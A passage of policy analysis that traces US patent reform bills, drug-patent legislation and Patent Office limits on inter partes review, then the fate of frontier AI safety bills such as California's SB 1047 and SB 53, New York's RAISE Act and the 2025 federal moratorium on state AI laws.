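In May 2019 Coons and Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican who chaired the Senate's intellectual property subcommittee, published a draft bill that would have abolished the courts' exceptions for abstract ideas, laws of nature and natural phenomena without putting a list of exclusions in their place. The subcommittee then heard 45 witnesses over three days in June. Tillis said he wanted to address all sides' concerns, according to IPWatchdog's *Gene Patent/Drug Pricing Concerns and Unintended Consequences Dominate Second Senate Hearing* (2019). Hans Sauer of BIO complained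 that critics spoke "as if innovative products fell from the sky".

The American Civil Liberties Union, which had represented the challengers in *Myriad*, warned that the draft would bring back gene patents. Tillis called that a "false narrative", but Fenwick's *Still No Shortage of Viewpoints as Eligibility Debate Moves to the Hill* reports that he wanted to reconsider the draft's definition of "utility", widen the exemption for experiments and make clear that the bill was not meant to promote patents on human genes. He did not introduce a revised bill in that Congress. Early in 2020 he said he saw no way forward unless the interested groups agreed.

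### PERA and PREVAIL

Tillis introduced the first Patent Eligibility Restoration Act, or PERA, in August 2022. He and Coons introduced a revised version in June 2023 and another in May 2025. *Is the 4th Time a Charm?*, a lawyer's analysis of the bill (Donaldson, 2026), treats the 2025 version as the fourth attempt, a count that includes the 2019 draft.

PERA would also abolish the courts' exceptions, but it would replace them with a list of exclusions. Under the 2025 version, nobody could patent a mathematical formula on its own, a process carried out solely in the mind, or an unmodified natural material or human gene. The list also excludes any process that is "substantially economic, financial, business, social, cultural, or artistic", and adding an ordinary computer to such a process would not make it patentable. This exclusion is a concession to banks and technology companies, the usual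 targets of business-method patent suits.

The two sponsors introduced the PREVAIL Act alongside the 2023 version of PERA. The PREVAIL Act revived the parts of the STRONGER Patents Act that dealt with challenges at the Patent Office, including the higher burden of proof. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved it 11 to 10 on November 21, 2024, according to Jenner & Block's *PREVAIL Act Advances to the Senate*.

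PREVAIL got that vote partly because the committee's chairman, Dick Durbin of Illinois, was a cosponsor. The committee had approved the Senate's 2009 and 2015 patent bills by wide margins, but ten members opposed PREVAIL. With that opposition and six weeks left in the Congress, the bill could not pass by unanimous consent, and the majority leader had little reason to spend days of floor time on it.

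Charles Grassley took over the committee in January 2025. PREVAIL was still in committee in August 2026, according to the Intellectual Property Owners Association's bill tracker, *119th Congress — IP Legislation Overview* (2026). So was the RESTORE Patent Rights Act, a separate bill to bring back the presumption in favour of injunctions.

### The hearing of July 14, 2026

The full Senate Judiciary Committee held a hearing on patent eligibility on July 14, 2026. The committee's *From Genes to Machines* (2026) lists four witnesses, two of whom supported PERA and two opposed it.

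Iancu, by then a former Patent Office director, testified for the bill. He co-chairs the Council for Innovation Promotion (C4IP), which lobbies for stronger patents. The other co-chair, David Kappos, ran the Patent Office under Obama, and C4IP's board includes Lamar Smith, who steered the America Invents Act through the House (C4IP, 2026). That act created inter partes review, which C4IP now wants Congress to restrict.

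*Testimony of Andrei Iancu* (2026) argued that courts had stretched the exceptions until they covered ordinary machines. In *Yu v. Apple* (2021), the Federal Circuit held that a digital camera with two lenses and two sensors was ineligible because it was directed to the abstract idea of using one picture to improve another. In another case, it rejected a method of manufacturing car driveshafts to reduce vibration, because the method relied on a law of physics. Iancu would judge such patents by the tests of novelty, obviousness and adequate description, which PERA would not change.

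J. John Lee testified for the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), which had pressed for the troll bills a decade earlier. In *Written Testimony of J. John Lee* (2026), he cited a study of every Federal Circuit eligibility decision from 2012 to 2023. The court had upheld district courts 85.3 percent of the time and the Patent Office 95.5 percent of the time, so Lee argued that the law could not be as chaotic as critics claimed. He also cited Gust, a small crowdfunding company that relied on *Alice* to beat a troll. In 2016 a judge made the troll pay Gust's legal fees.

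The affirmance figures are good evidence that judges agree with one another, but they don't show that the judges draw the line in the right place. In Iancu's strongest example, medical diagnostics, the rule is harsh but predictable. He quoted Federal Circuit judge Kimberly Moore, who wrote in 2019 that since *Mayo* the court had held "every single diagnostic claim" before it ineligible.

Both men also cited economy-wide figures that are weak evidence about eligibility, because many things besides section 101 affect them. Lee noted that American firms received 75 percent of the world's venture capital for AI in 2025, and Iancu noted that China led in 66 of 74 critical technologies in one ranking.

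Their studies of individual firms are more informative. Lee cited research in which venture funding in the industries most affected by the eligibility rulings rose 42 percent relative to other industries that rely on patents, mainly because trolls became less active. Iancu answered that averages hide the firms that lost. He cited a study of thousands of firms in which large companies had higher profits and fewer lawsuits after *Alice*, while smaller ones faced more competition and lost value. Both findings could be right, in which case PERA would help some small companies that own software patents and hurt others that trolls sue.

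### Gene patents and the cost of tests

Debra Leonard, a retired pathology professor, made the argument that seems to have troubled senators most. She is a past president of the Association for Molecular Pathology, which brought the *Myriad* case. *Statement of Debra Leonard* (2026) describes her experience running a hospital laboratory when companies could patent genes. One patent owner demanded $12.50 per test for Canavan disease, a fatal childhood disorder, and capped the number of tests. Another company would not license its Alzheimer's gene patent and charged $195 for a test that her laboratory had sold for $100.50.

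Modern tests read many genes at once, which would multiply such fees. Leonard put the Canavan fee at about $25 in today's money. More than 40 genes are linked to spinocerebellar ataxia, a disease that causes loss of coordination. If a different owner held the patent on each gene and charged $25, a laboratory would pay $1,000 per patient. Any owner who refused to license could prevent the laboratory from offering the full test.

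Leonard reported that Myriad, the company in the 2013 case, billed about $4,000 to sequence two breast-cancer genes before the ruling. Another company told senators in 2024 that patients could get panels of dozens of genes for a couple of hundred dollars. Competition after the ruling surely lowered prices, but the cost of sequencing DNA also fell steeply over the same years, so the ruling does not explain the whole difference.

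PERA's supporters reply that the bill excludes unmodified human genes from patent eligibility, even when they have been isolated from the body. Sue Peschin, who heads the Alliance for Aging Research and was the hearing's other witness for the bill, told Grassley that it would not make naturally occurring genes eligible (Peschin 2026, *Questions for the Record*).

But under the next clause, a gene stops being "unmodified" if someone has "purified, enriched, or otherwise altered" it, or has used it in a useful invention or discovery. Leonard objected that every genetic test starts by purifying and enriching the patient's DNA. On her reading, the exception would not cover any gene that is being tested. Her reading fits the words well, since it is hard to see how a laboratory could isolate a gene without purifying it.

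Eligibility is also only the first of several tests for a patent. Nobody could now patent a gene sequence that scientists published years ago, because it is no longer new. But the novelty requirement rules out patents only on what is already known, and Leonard pointed to a federal research programme that in 2024 reported more than 275 million genetic variants new to science.

Law360's *Patent Eligibility Bill Divides Senators Over Health Costs* describes several senators as strong supporters of the bill and others as worried about health spending. Tillis was willing to adjust the bill to address concerns about gene patenting, according to *Tillis Signals Willingness to Tweak PERA Amid Gene Patenting Concerns* (McDermott, 2026). Donaldson reported that senators urged the witnesses to meet afterwards and settle their differences, much as Leahy had once urged both sides to agree on patent trolls.

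PERA was still a proposal on November 19, when Crane (2026) described what it would mean for diagnostics. The bill will lapse when the present Congress ends unless both chambers pass it first. Donaldson thought the next Congress was a more realistic target, but at least two of the bill's champions will be gone by then, including Tillis, who has led the effort since 2019 and did not run for re-election.

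### The CREATES Act

Drug-price bills began with narrower aims. To win approval for a generic, a company has to compare it with samples of the brand-name drug and show that the two work the same way in the body. Some brand-name companies refused to sell samples, or cited safety programmes that restricted who could handle the drug. They could keep a competitor out this way even without a valid, unexpired patent.

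The CREATES Act lets the generic company sue for the samples. If the generic company offers normal commercial terms and the brand-name company still refuses without good reason, a judge can order the sale, award legal fees and add a penalty of up to the drug's revenue during the delay. Leahy and Grassley had been among the sponsors since 2016. Congress passed the act in December 2019 as part of a large spending law, so it didn't need separate time on the Senate floor.

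The Congressional Budget Office had estimated that the bill would save the government more than $3 billion over ten years, because Medicare and other programmes would buy cheaper generics sooner. Lawmakers welcome such bills in spending laws because the savings can help pay for something else. In 2015 the same kind of estimate had worked against the drug makers' request for an exemption from inter partes review.

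CREATES also left patents alone. It attacked a tactic that few people would defend in public, and no drug maker lost any patent rights.

### Patent thickets and the Senate

A patent thicket is a large group of overlapping patents on one product. Each may be weak, but a competitor has to defeat or avoid all of them. In 2019, John Cornyn, a Texas Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, proposed letting the FTC treat thickets as a breach of competition law. They later replaced that idea with a cap on how many patents the maker of a biologic, a drug produced in living cells, could assert against a company making a near-copy, known as a biosimilar. The maker could assert no more than 20 of certain patents, mainly those filed more than four years after the drug's approval.

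The Senate passed this bill, the Affordable Prescriptions for Patients Act, by unanimous consent in July 2024, even though drug makers had many allies there. But the bill's supporters had already made it mild, since the 20 late patents it allowed were still enough for a long lawsuit. The House did not vote on it before that Congress ended. The Senate passed a new version on July 21, 2026.

The sponsors used a separate bill, the Drug Competition Enhancement Act, to try to stop "product hopping", in which a company moves patients to a slightly altered version of a drug shortly before generics of the old one arrive. The Judiciary Committee approved the bill in April 2025, but IPO's tracker showed no floor vote 16 months later. A ban on deals in which a brand-name company pays a generic rival to stay off the market had also gone 16 months without a floor vote.

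The ETHIC Act, which was still in committee, would go further than the 20-patent cap. It would let an owner assert only one patent from each family of patents on obvious variations of one invention. The Patent Office grants such patents if the owner files a "terminal disclaimer", which makes them expire together and keeps them under one owner. They do not lengthen protection, but each is a separate patent for a generic company to fight in court. If the company had an 80 percent chance of defeating each of ten such patents, and the results were independent, it would have about an 11 percent chance of defeating all ten.

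In practice the results are not independent, since an argument that defeats one patent will often defeat its close relatives. IPPI (2026), an academic centre at the University of Akron's law school, told the Judiciary Committee that the number of patents does not predict when generics arrive. It cited a study of 131 top-selling drugs that found no significant link between patent counts and the length of effective protection, and noted that for decades generics have reached the market about 13 to 14 years after launch. Those averages are a fair answer to the claim that every late patent is abuse, but they are weaker evidence about the few very profitable drugs for which a delay costs most. *Patent Thickets, Product Hops, and Skinny Labels* (2026), from the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, repeats an estimate that the thickets around five drugs each cost between $1.8 billion and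 $7.6 billion a year.

### The health committee's bills of June 2026

On June 17, 2026, a different Senate committee, responsible for health, approved two bills aimed at brand-name drug companies, according to *Anti-Pharma Patent Bills Advance During Senate HELP Committee Hearing* (McDermott, 2026). One of them, the Medication Affordability and Patent Integrity Act, from Maggie Hassan, a New Hampshire Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, would require drug companies to send the Patent Office material they had given the Food and Drug Administration. Companies would also have to certify that what they told the two agencies was consistent, so they could no longer tell one that a formulation was routine and the other that it was a breakthrough.

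Patent owners feared the penalty most. C4IP's *5 Ways the Medication Affordability and Patent Integrity Act* (2026) argued that an honest mistake could make a patent unenforceable, and that competitors would search each other's filings for discrepancies. The *Therasense* ruling was meant to stop that kind of litigation, so the bill would undo part of what drug makers had won in 2011, though only for drug patents.

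### Why narrow bills went further

| Bill | What it would do | Furthest stage reached by August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| STRONGER Patents Act (2017, 2019) | Restrict inter partes review and restore injunctions | Subcommittee hearing |
| PERA (2022, 2023, 2025) | Replace the courts' eligibility exceptions with a short list | Full committee hearing |
| PREVAIL Act (2023, 2025) | Restrict inter partes review | Approved in committee, 11–10, in 2024 |
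| CREATES Act (2016–2019) | Give generic companies access to samples | Law since December 2019 |
| Affordable Prescriptions for Patients Act | Cap the late patents a biologic maker can assert | Passed the Senate in 2024 and 2026 |
| Drug Competition Enhancement Act | Let the FTC act against product hopping | Approved in committee in 2025 |
| Medication Affordability and Patent Integrity Act | Make companies tell two agencies the same thing | Approved in committee in June 2026 |

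Regardless of their merits, the drug-price bills had political advantages over PERA. Voters care about drug prices, while few have a view on section 101. R Street cites polling in which six in ten Americans worried about drug prices and four in ten had skipped doses or found other ways to save money. Each bill also targeted one practice by one industry, so technology companies, retailers and banks had no reason to join the opposition. PERA, by contrast, affected nearly everyone who owns a patent or gets sued over one.

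The drug-patent bills split the patent owners' allies in Congress more clearly than they split the patent-owner trade groups. IPO, whose members come from many industries, opposed six of those on its August list. It had no board position on PERA, probably because its members could not agree on one. Durbin cosponsored both PREVAIL and the cap on biologic patents. Tillis and Coons both cosponsored a bill that IPO opposed, which would make the Patent Office and the drug regulator work together on drug patents.

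In *America's Technology-Neutral Patent System Is a Competitive Advantage* (2026), Kappos defended the drug industry on the principle that patent rights should not depend on the type of technology. His argument is less persuasive because PhRMA and BIO asked in 2015 to exempt only drug patents from inter partes review.

Drug makers have still prevented most of the change. CREATES is the only bill in the table that became law, and it passed seven years ago. In June 2026, IPO's *Key IP Issues Continue to Advance Amid a Compressed Legislative Calendar* suggested that bills with committee approval and no organised opposition might be attached to year-end spending or defence laws. The drug-patent bills do face organised opposition. *Republicans contend with lack of drug policy action, despite controlling Congress* (LaPointe, 2026) reported that industry pushback and delays had stalled them by November.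 Witnesses at another Judiciary Committee hearing on November 17 blamed both drug makers, who benefit when the blame is shared, and pharmacy benefit managers, the middlemen who negotiate prices for insurers.

The Supreme Court also settled a dispute over generic drug labels. Generic companies may sell a drug for its unpatented uses by leaving the patented ones off the label, but brand-name companies had sued some that did so. On June 4, 2026, a House subcommittee took up a bill to protect these "skinny labels." A Supreme Court ruling the same day achieved the bill's purpose, according to IPO.

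### How the Patent Office restricted inter partes review

Patent owners got much of what they wanted from PREVAIL without Congress. The 2011 law sets a threshold for opening an inter partes review but does not require the director to open every review that meets it. Coke Morgan Stewart, who became acting director in January 2025, used that discretion to turn away challenges that met the threshold.

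The office had already gone back and forth on this. Under Iancu, it began refusing reviews when a court was likely to hold a trial on the same patent first. A defendant sued in a fast court could lose its chance of a review, however strong its case. In 2022 President Biden's director, Kathi Vidal, told the judges not to refuse on that ground if the challenge was compelling, or if the challenger promised not to repeat its arguments in court.

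Stewart (2026) described the changes that followed in *IP at a Crossroads*, a November speech. In February 2025 the office withdrew Vidal's instructions. In March it split the decision in two, so that a challenge could fail on policy grounds before anyone considered whether the patent was valid. Later that year the director took over the decisions from the office's judges. The office also stopped letting challengers use expert testimony to fill gaps in the earlier patents and publications they relied on.

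One new ground for refusal was "settled expectations", the idea that people invest in reliance on a patent that has stood for years. This describes a university that licensed a patent to a start-up, or a drug company that built a factory, but it fits badly when a troll buys a ten-year-old patent and sues a retailer that had never heard of it. The retailer had no reason to challenge the patent earlier, and when it does, the patent's age counts against the challenge.

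Stewart acknowledged that filings for inter partes review fell and that challengers turned to ex parte reexamination, an older procedure in which the office takes another look at a patent. Reexamination costs less, and Stewart said it was sometimes faster. But the challenger has almost no part in the case after filing the request, while the owner can argue with the examiner and rewrite the patent's claims. The office has since let owners respond before it decides whether to reexamine.

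Patent owners of every kind gained, including trolls. Drug makers gained something close to the protection they had failed to get in 2015, at least for their older patents, and no budget office had to estimate what it would cost Medicare. Technology companies lost the most, although the law that created inter partes review had not changed.

Stewart wanted Congress to write these changes into law because she worried that a future director could reverse them. Technology companies have seen the policy change with each new administration, so they may do better to wait for another director than to bargain over PREVAIL.

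## 2023–2025: The first frontier AI safety bills, from California to Congress

The first frontier AI bills would have required companies to do what they had already said they would do. In May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a Senate committee that the government should license the most capable models. That July, leading developers gave the White House voluntary commitments on safety testing, and in September Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal published an outline for a federal licensing law. Congress never voted on it. In May 2024, 16 companies promised at a summit in Seoul to publish plans for managing severe risks. But OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed a bill by Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, that would have made such plans compulsory in California.

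### What SB 1047 would have required

Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The final text covered models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations at a cost above $100 million (California Legislature, *Senate Bill No. 1047*, 2024). The most advanced models of the time had used roughly a tenth as many operations, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024).

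Before training a covered model, a developer would have had to protect it against theft, build a way to shut it down, and publish a "safety and security protocol", a written plan for testing the model and limiting its risks. Before release, the developer would have had to assess whether the model could cause a "critical harm". Critical harms were mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; mass casualties or $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure, or from a model committing what would be a serious crime if a person did it; and other harms of similar severity. The developer could not have released the model if an unreasonable risk of such a harm remained.

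Developers would also have had to hire an outside auditor every year from 2026, report safety incidents to the state's attorney general within 72 hours, and file a yearly statement of compliance signed by a senior executive. Cloud companies would have had to identify any customer buying enough computing power to train a covered model.

The maximum fine depended on the cost of training. For a model trained with $200 million of computing power, it would have been $20 million for a first violation and $60 million for a later one. But the attorney general could have collected these fines only for violations that harmed people or property or posed an imminent threat to public safety. For other violations, the state would have relied mainly on court orders.

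Under the bill, courts would also have considered several factors in judging whether a developer had taken reasonable care, including how its protocol compared with those of companies with comparable models. If criminals had used a model to shut down a power grid, and its developer had tested for that danger less thoroughly than its competitors, the state would have found it easier to show that the developer was careless. A company's legal risk would therefore have grown if its rivals improved their safety work and it did not.

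### Three kinds of opponent

Three advocacy groups sponsored SB 1047: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and Encode Justice. The state Senate passed an early version 32 to 1 in May, according to LegiScan's *CA SB1047*, and opposition grew over the summer.

OpenAI objected mainly to California's involvement. In a letter to Wiener, OpenAI (2024) supported the aim of safe development but said that weapons risks were a national security matter that federal agencies had the expertise to handle, and that states should keep to subjects such as deepfakes and bias in hiring. Wiener replied that the company had not criticised a single provision, according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). He was nearly right, since OpenAI disputed who should enforce the duties and said very little about the duties themselves.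 Only withdrawing the bill could therefore have satisfied the company.

Venture investors said the bill would hurt start-ups. Andreessen Horowitz (2024), which had invested in nearly 100 AI companies, argued that the $100 million threshold would not protect small firms because several had already raised more than that. But a company can raise $100 million without spending it on one training run. The firm also warned that the computing power used in training was growing 4.1-fold a year. At that rate, a developer using a tenth of the bill's computing limit would reach it in about 20 months. Even then, the $100 million cost test would have applied, and no state agency could lower it.

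Some of the firm's other complaints were stronger. The version of the bill it criticised covered heavily fine-tuned models (existing models that someone has trained further) regardless of what the fine-tuning cost. It also required executives to certify their models' risks under penalty of perjury, though the science of testing was immature.

Meta had a different problem because it let outsiders download its most capable models. In a letter quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*, Meta vice president Rob Sherman complained of "unrealistic obligations on open source providers." The shutdown duty covered only models that the developer controlled. But a developer also had to take reasonable care that modified copies would not cause critical harm, and it stayed responsible for a copy unless someone else spent more than $10 million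 and used a large amount of computing power to fine-tune it.

The Assembly committee doubted that a developer could give such a guarantee. Fine-tuning on about 200,000 tokens (pieces of text) could change a model's behaviour, while training OpenAI's GPT-4 took an estimated 13 trillion. A company that runs its models on its own servers can watch what customers do to them, but Meta could not. Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, shared some of these concerns and wrote to lawmakers with Hugging Face and EleutherAI, which both distribute open models (Mozilla (2024)).

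Google and Microsoft also sent lawmakers long letters. The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024) noted that these letters, like Meta's, included little about the bill's whistleblower protections. This suggests the companies saw those protections as either easy to accept or awkward to attack.

Several of California's Democrats in Congress opposed the bill too. Zoe Lofgren, who had tried to help defendants in the 2011 patent bill, told Wiener that she rarely commented on state legislation but felt obliged to this time (House Science Committee Democrats (2024)). OpenAI quoted her warning that companies might leave California or withhold their models from the state.

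### Amendments that moved one company

Anthropic opposed the early bill but offered to support a different one. In a July 23 letter, Anthropic (2024) asked legislators to stop deciding in advance what a good safety plan contains. Under its proposal, companies would publish their plans and be truthful about them, and a developer would share liability if a poor plan contributed to a catastrophe.

Anthropic also wanted to remove the proposed Frontier Model Division, a new state regulator, from the bill and to extend the deadline for reporting incidents from 72 hours to 15 days. It asked legislators to drop the checks on cloud customers and a rule requiring uniform prices for computing power and models. It said the checks duplicated federal requirements and the pricing rule was irrelevant to catastrophic risk. Both rules would have applied to Amazon and Google, cloud companies that had invested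 in Anthropic.

The Assembly Appropriations Committee amended the bill in mid-August. It removed the division, the pricing rule and the threat of perjury charges, limited the largest fines to cases of harm or imminent danger, and replaced a duty to give "reasonable assurance" of safety with a duty to take "reasonable care". It kept the cloud checks, the 72-hour deadline and the ban on risky releases. Some of the work planned for the division went to an existing state agency, whose rules would need approval from a Board of Frontier Models.

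On August 21 Anthropic (2024) told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs", but that it was not certain. It still disliked the agency's power to set binding rules for auditors and the attorney general's power to seek court orders before any harm had happened. CalMatters (2024) reported that Elon Musk, whose company xAI also trains large models, backed the bill.

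Anthropic already had the kind of safety plan the bill required, so complying would have been cheaper for it than for rivals without one. In its letter, Anthropic complained that some companies had still not adopted plans and that others were vague about theirs. This commercial interest helps explain why Anthropic accepted audits and liability while its competitors fought the bill, though it does not make the argument wrong.

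None of the main opponents changed sides. OpenAI sent its letter on the same day as Anthropic's, about a week after the committee amended the bill. In an August 19 letter to the Assembly's speaker, Lofgren and other members of Congress acknowledged the changes but still saw "substantial problems" (House Science Committee Democrats (2024)). Meta repeated its opposition after the bill passed.

The Assembly approved the amended bill by about three to one on August 28. The Senate agreed the next day, 29 to 9, according to *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*, from Senator Scott Wiener's office. Although the bill was milder than in May, Senate votes against it had risen from one to nine.

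### The veto

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on September 29. In his message to the Senate, Newsom (2024) agreed that California had a role in the matter and should not wait for a catastrophe. But he objected that the bill regulated models by size and cost. He argued that smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous, and that a large model doing harmless work would face the same strict rules as one in a high-risk setting.

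Newsom's objections differed from the industry's. Andreessen Horowitz had said that the bill would reach too many small developers, while Newsom said it ignored small models that might be dangerous, so Wiener could not have satisfied both. Newsom also noted in his veto message that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, which may have weighed more with him than the threshold. A year later he signed a bill with the same threshold of 10^26 operations.

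The Legislature did not try to override the veto, which would have required two-thirds of each chamber, or 27 senators and 54 Assembly members. The Senate had enough votes on paper, but the Assembly, with 48, was six short.

Newsom stopped a measure that a majority supported, as Specter had done with the 2008 patent bill. Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024) described a divided technology industry, in which Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed the bill and Anthropic and Musk cautiously supported it. A governor who wanted to veto the bill could use the opponents' technical objections, and no unified industry was asking him to sign.

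### Professors without their universities

Academics were prominent on both sides, but mostly as individuals. Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto, who had left Google in 2023, and Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal supported SB 1047. Both are pioneers of the methods behind current AI. Hinton wanted "legislation with real teeth". Andrew Ng and Fei-Fei Li, both of Stanford, criticised the bill. Li argued in *Fortune* that it would discourage companies from releasing open models, which university researchers depend on because they cannot afford to train their own. Li also had a business interest as co-founder of World Labs, a start-up that Andreessen Horowitz had funded.

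Hinton and Bengio thought the capabilities of the largest models were themselves a risk, so the law should regulate developers. Ng instead wanted to regulate harmful uses, because the maker of a general-purpose tool cannot foresee them all. This disagreement has practical consequences for open models. If a developer is held responsible for dangerous modifications, it may stop releasing the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and university laboratories would lose access along with everyone else.

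According to *Bloomers 5 SB 1047 Support Update*, from the opponents' newsletter From the New World, some university laboratories belonged to the AI Alliance, a group founded by IBM and Meta that issued its own statement during the campaign against SB 1047. The member laboratories did not necessarily all agree with the statement. Universities had lobbied Congress as institutions over patents because weaker remedies threatened their royalties. SB 1047 did not threaten their income, and no university was spending $100 million to train a model.

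The bill did offer universities something in CalCompute, a public computing cluster that would have given researchers and start-ups cheaper access to computing power for AI research. Wiener had placed it in the state's technology department, but he promised the Assembly committee that he would move it into the university system. The final bill directed a 14-member consortium, which included people from universities and national laboratories, to try to establish the cluster within the University of California.

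But the CalCompute consortium only had to write a plan, and even that depended on the Legislature providing money in a later budget. In the R Street Institute's *Coalition Urges Governor Newsom To Consider Vetoing SB 1047*, eight business and policy groups opposed to the bill complained that CalCompute was now a "mere feasibility study". CalCompute was too uncertain to give a university much reason to lobby for the whole bill.

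Academics had more influence after the veto. Newsom asked Li and other experts to help the state design "workable guardrails", according to TechRepublic's *California Governor Vetoes Proposed AI Safety Bill*. Their working group, which Li led with Jennifer Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment, reported in June 2025. It favoured transparency, incident reports and whistleblower protections. Wiener rewrote his next bill to follow its recommendations, so Li, a critic of SB 1047, helped shape its replacement.

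### SB 53 and the RAISE Act

Newsom signed that bill, SB 53, on September 29, 2025, exactly a year after the veto. New York's legislature had passed the RAISE Act that June, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December on condition that legislators change it the following year, as New York governors often do. As passed, the act banned releases that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm and allowed fines of up to $10 million, or $30 million for repeat violations. The March 2026 amendment removed the ban and cut the fines.

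The table draws on the text of SB 1047 and, for the later laws, on the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* and the statutes.

| Provision | SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | SB 53, signed in 2025 | RAISE Act, as amended in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety plan | Must meet a standard of reasonable care | Company decides its content, publishes it and must follow it | Much the same as SB 53 |
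| Ban on risky releases | Yes | No | No |
| Yearly outside audit | Yes | No | No |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Maximum fine | 10 percent of computing cost, then 30 percent, after harm or an imminent threat | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Checks on cloud customers | Yes | No | No |
| Whistleblower protection | Broad, including contractors | Narrower, mainly for safety staff | None of its own |
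| Public computing cluster | Plan only, if funded | Plan only, if funded | No |

SB 53 is weaker than SB 1047 on nearly every point of comparison, but its fines are easier to impose. A company that publishes no safety plan, or breaks its own plan, can face a penalty before anyone has been hurt.

Anthropic endorsed SB 53 three weeks before Newsom signed it. Anthropic (2025) said it had considered the lessons of SB 1047 and would have preferred a federal law, but that AI would keep advancing before Washington reached agreement. The new bill met most of Anthropic's requests from 2024. It created no new regulator to judge safety plans, left out the checks on cloud customers, and allowed 15 days for most reports.

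SB 53 also left out incentives to make safety plans effective, which Anthropic had named as one of three essentials in its 2024 letter to Newsom. Anthropic had warned that with transparency alone, a company could publish a very weak plan and face nothing worse than public disapproval. SB 53 is open to that criticism because it does not make a developer liable for a catastrophe that a poor plan helped to cause. Anthropic endorsed the bill anyway, presumably because it preferred a weak law to another veto.

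OpenAI did not endorse SB 53 before it passed. In August 2025 it asked Newsom to treat companies as complying with state rules if they had signed the European Union's code of practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency. The final law lets the state accept some federal reporting rules in place of its own, and OpenAI welcomed that provision after Newsom signed the bill. The provision addressed OpenAI's main complaint of 2024, that regulation belonged in Washington, more directly than lighter duties would have.

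Meta called SB 53 a positive step. Unlike SB 1047, the law did not hold developers responsible for what other people did to downloaded models, which was fairly clearly the change that mattered most to Meta. Andreessen Horowitz had criticised nearly every part of SB 1047. Most of those parts were gone from SB 53, but the firm still objected to states regulating how companies develop models.

New York's RAISE Act gives limited evidence of which duties mattered to AI companies. Anthropic had said a 72-hour deadline would distract people responding to an incident, yet both Anthropic and OpenAI spoke favourably of the act when Hochul signed it with that deadline. The companies could evidently tolerate the short deadline, whereas the release ban and larger fines had drawn strong opposition. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark had criticised the June version partly because it might impose multimillion-dollar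 fines for minor breaches.

Companies may have relaxed for reasons besides SB 53's milder text. By late 2025 they had failed to persuade Congress to block state laws, and a short disclosure statute that several states might copy was better for them than many different ones. Meta and Andreessen Horowitz were also funding super PACs, which can spend without limit on elections. Senator Scott Wiener's office said SB 53 would write the voluntary commitments of Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic into law, the same argument he had made for SB 1047. The argument worked better once the bill required little more than the companies had promised.

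### How a moratorium on state laws lost by 99 to 1

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a large tax and spending bill that included a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. The moratorium would have stopped states from enforcing almost any law that restricted AI models or automated decision systems, while sparing laws that made AI easier to use. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican who had voted for the bill, said afterwards that she had not known about the moratorium and would have voted no if she had.

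The budget bill appealed to supporters of the moratorium on state AI laws because the Senate can pass budget legislation with a simple majority. A separate moratorium would have needed 60 votes. But Senate rules limit such bills to provisions that affect the budget, so Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee, tied the moratorium to federal broadband money. A state that wanted the money would have had to stop enforcing its AI laws.

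Large technology companies supported the proposed ten-year ban on state AI regulation, partly through their trade groups, but Anthropic did not. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in *The New York Times* in June that the ban was too blunt for a technology changing so quickly, and proposed a federal transparency rule instead.

Concern about frontier safety was a small part of the opposition to the moratorium. Forty attorneys general from both parties wrote against it, as did 17 Republican governors. Children's safety groups wanted to keep laws on chatbots and sexual deepfakes. Musicians wanted to protect laws such as Tennessee's, which forbids using AI to imitate a singer's voice without permission. Unions, consumer groups and conservatives who distrusted large technology companies joined them. Because the moratorium threatened all these laws at once, groups with little else in common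 could ask senators for the same vote without agreeing on how to regulate AI.

Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, briefly agreed with Cruz on a five-year version that exempted child-safety laws and laws protecting artists. Her allies objected that the exemptions would not apply if a law placed an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI, which a company could easily claim in court. Blackburn withdrew from the deal and joined Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, in seeking to strike the whole provision. The Senate struck it on July 1 by a vote of 99 to 1.

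Thom Tillis, the chief sponsor of the patent eligibility bills, cast the only dissenting vote. Cruz voted with the majority once he had lost. The margin overstates support for state AI laws, because many of the 99 senators were willing to override the states on some terms, and few were expressing a view about frontier models. The vote does show that a proposal to limit state AI laws without setting a federal standard, which offered its opponents almost nothing, could not unite even the Republican majority.

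### Cruz's list

Cruz introduced the SANDBOX Act in September 2025 as the first part of a broader framework for AI policy. The bill would have let a company ask the White House's science office to waive or change a federal rule that impeded an AI product, if the company described the risks and how it would limit them. The bill would not itself have overridden state laws, though Cruz's wider framework aimed to prevent conflicting state rules.

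The Senate Commerce Committee's *List of Supporting Organizations of Sen. Cruz's AI Framework* has 25 names. They include Meta, Microsoft, Dell, the chip designer Arm, the software company Moveworks and one venture capital firm, Andreessen Horowitz. Most of the others are trade associations and free-market or conservative groups. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are not listed, although trade groups on the list represent many technology companies. At least five of the 25 supporters had opposed SB 1047: Meta, Andreessen Horowitz, NetChoice, TechNet and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce.

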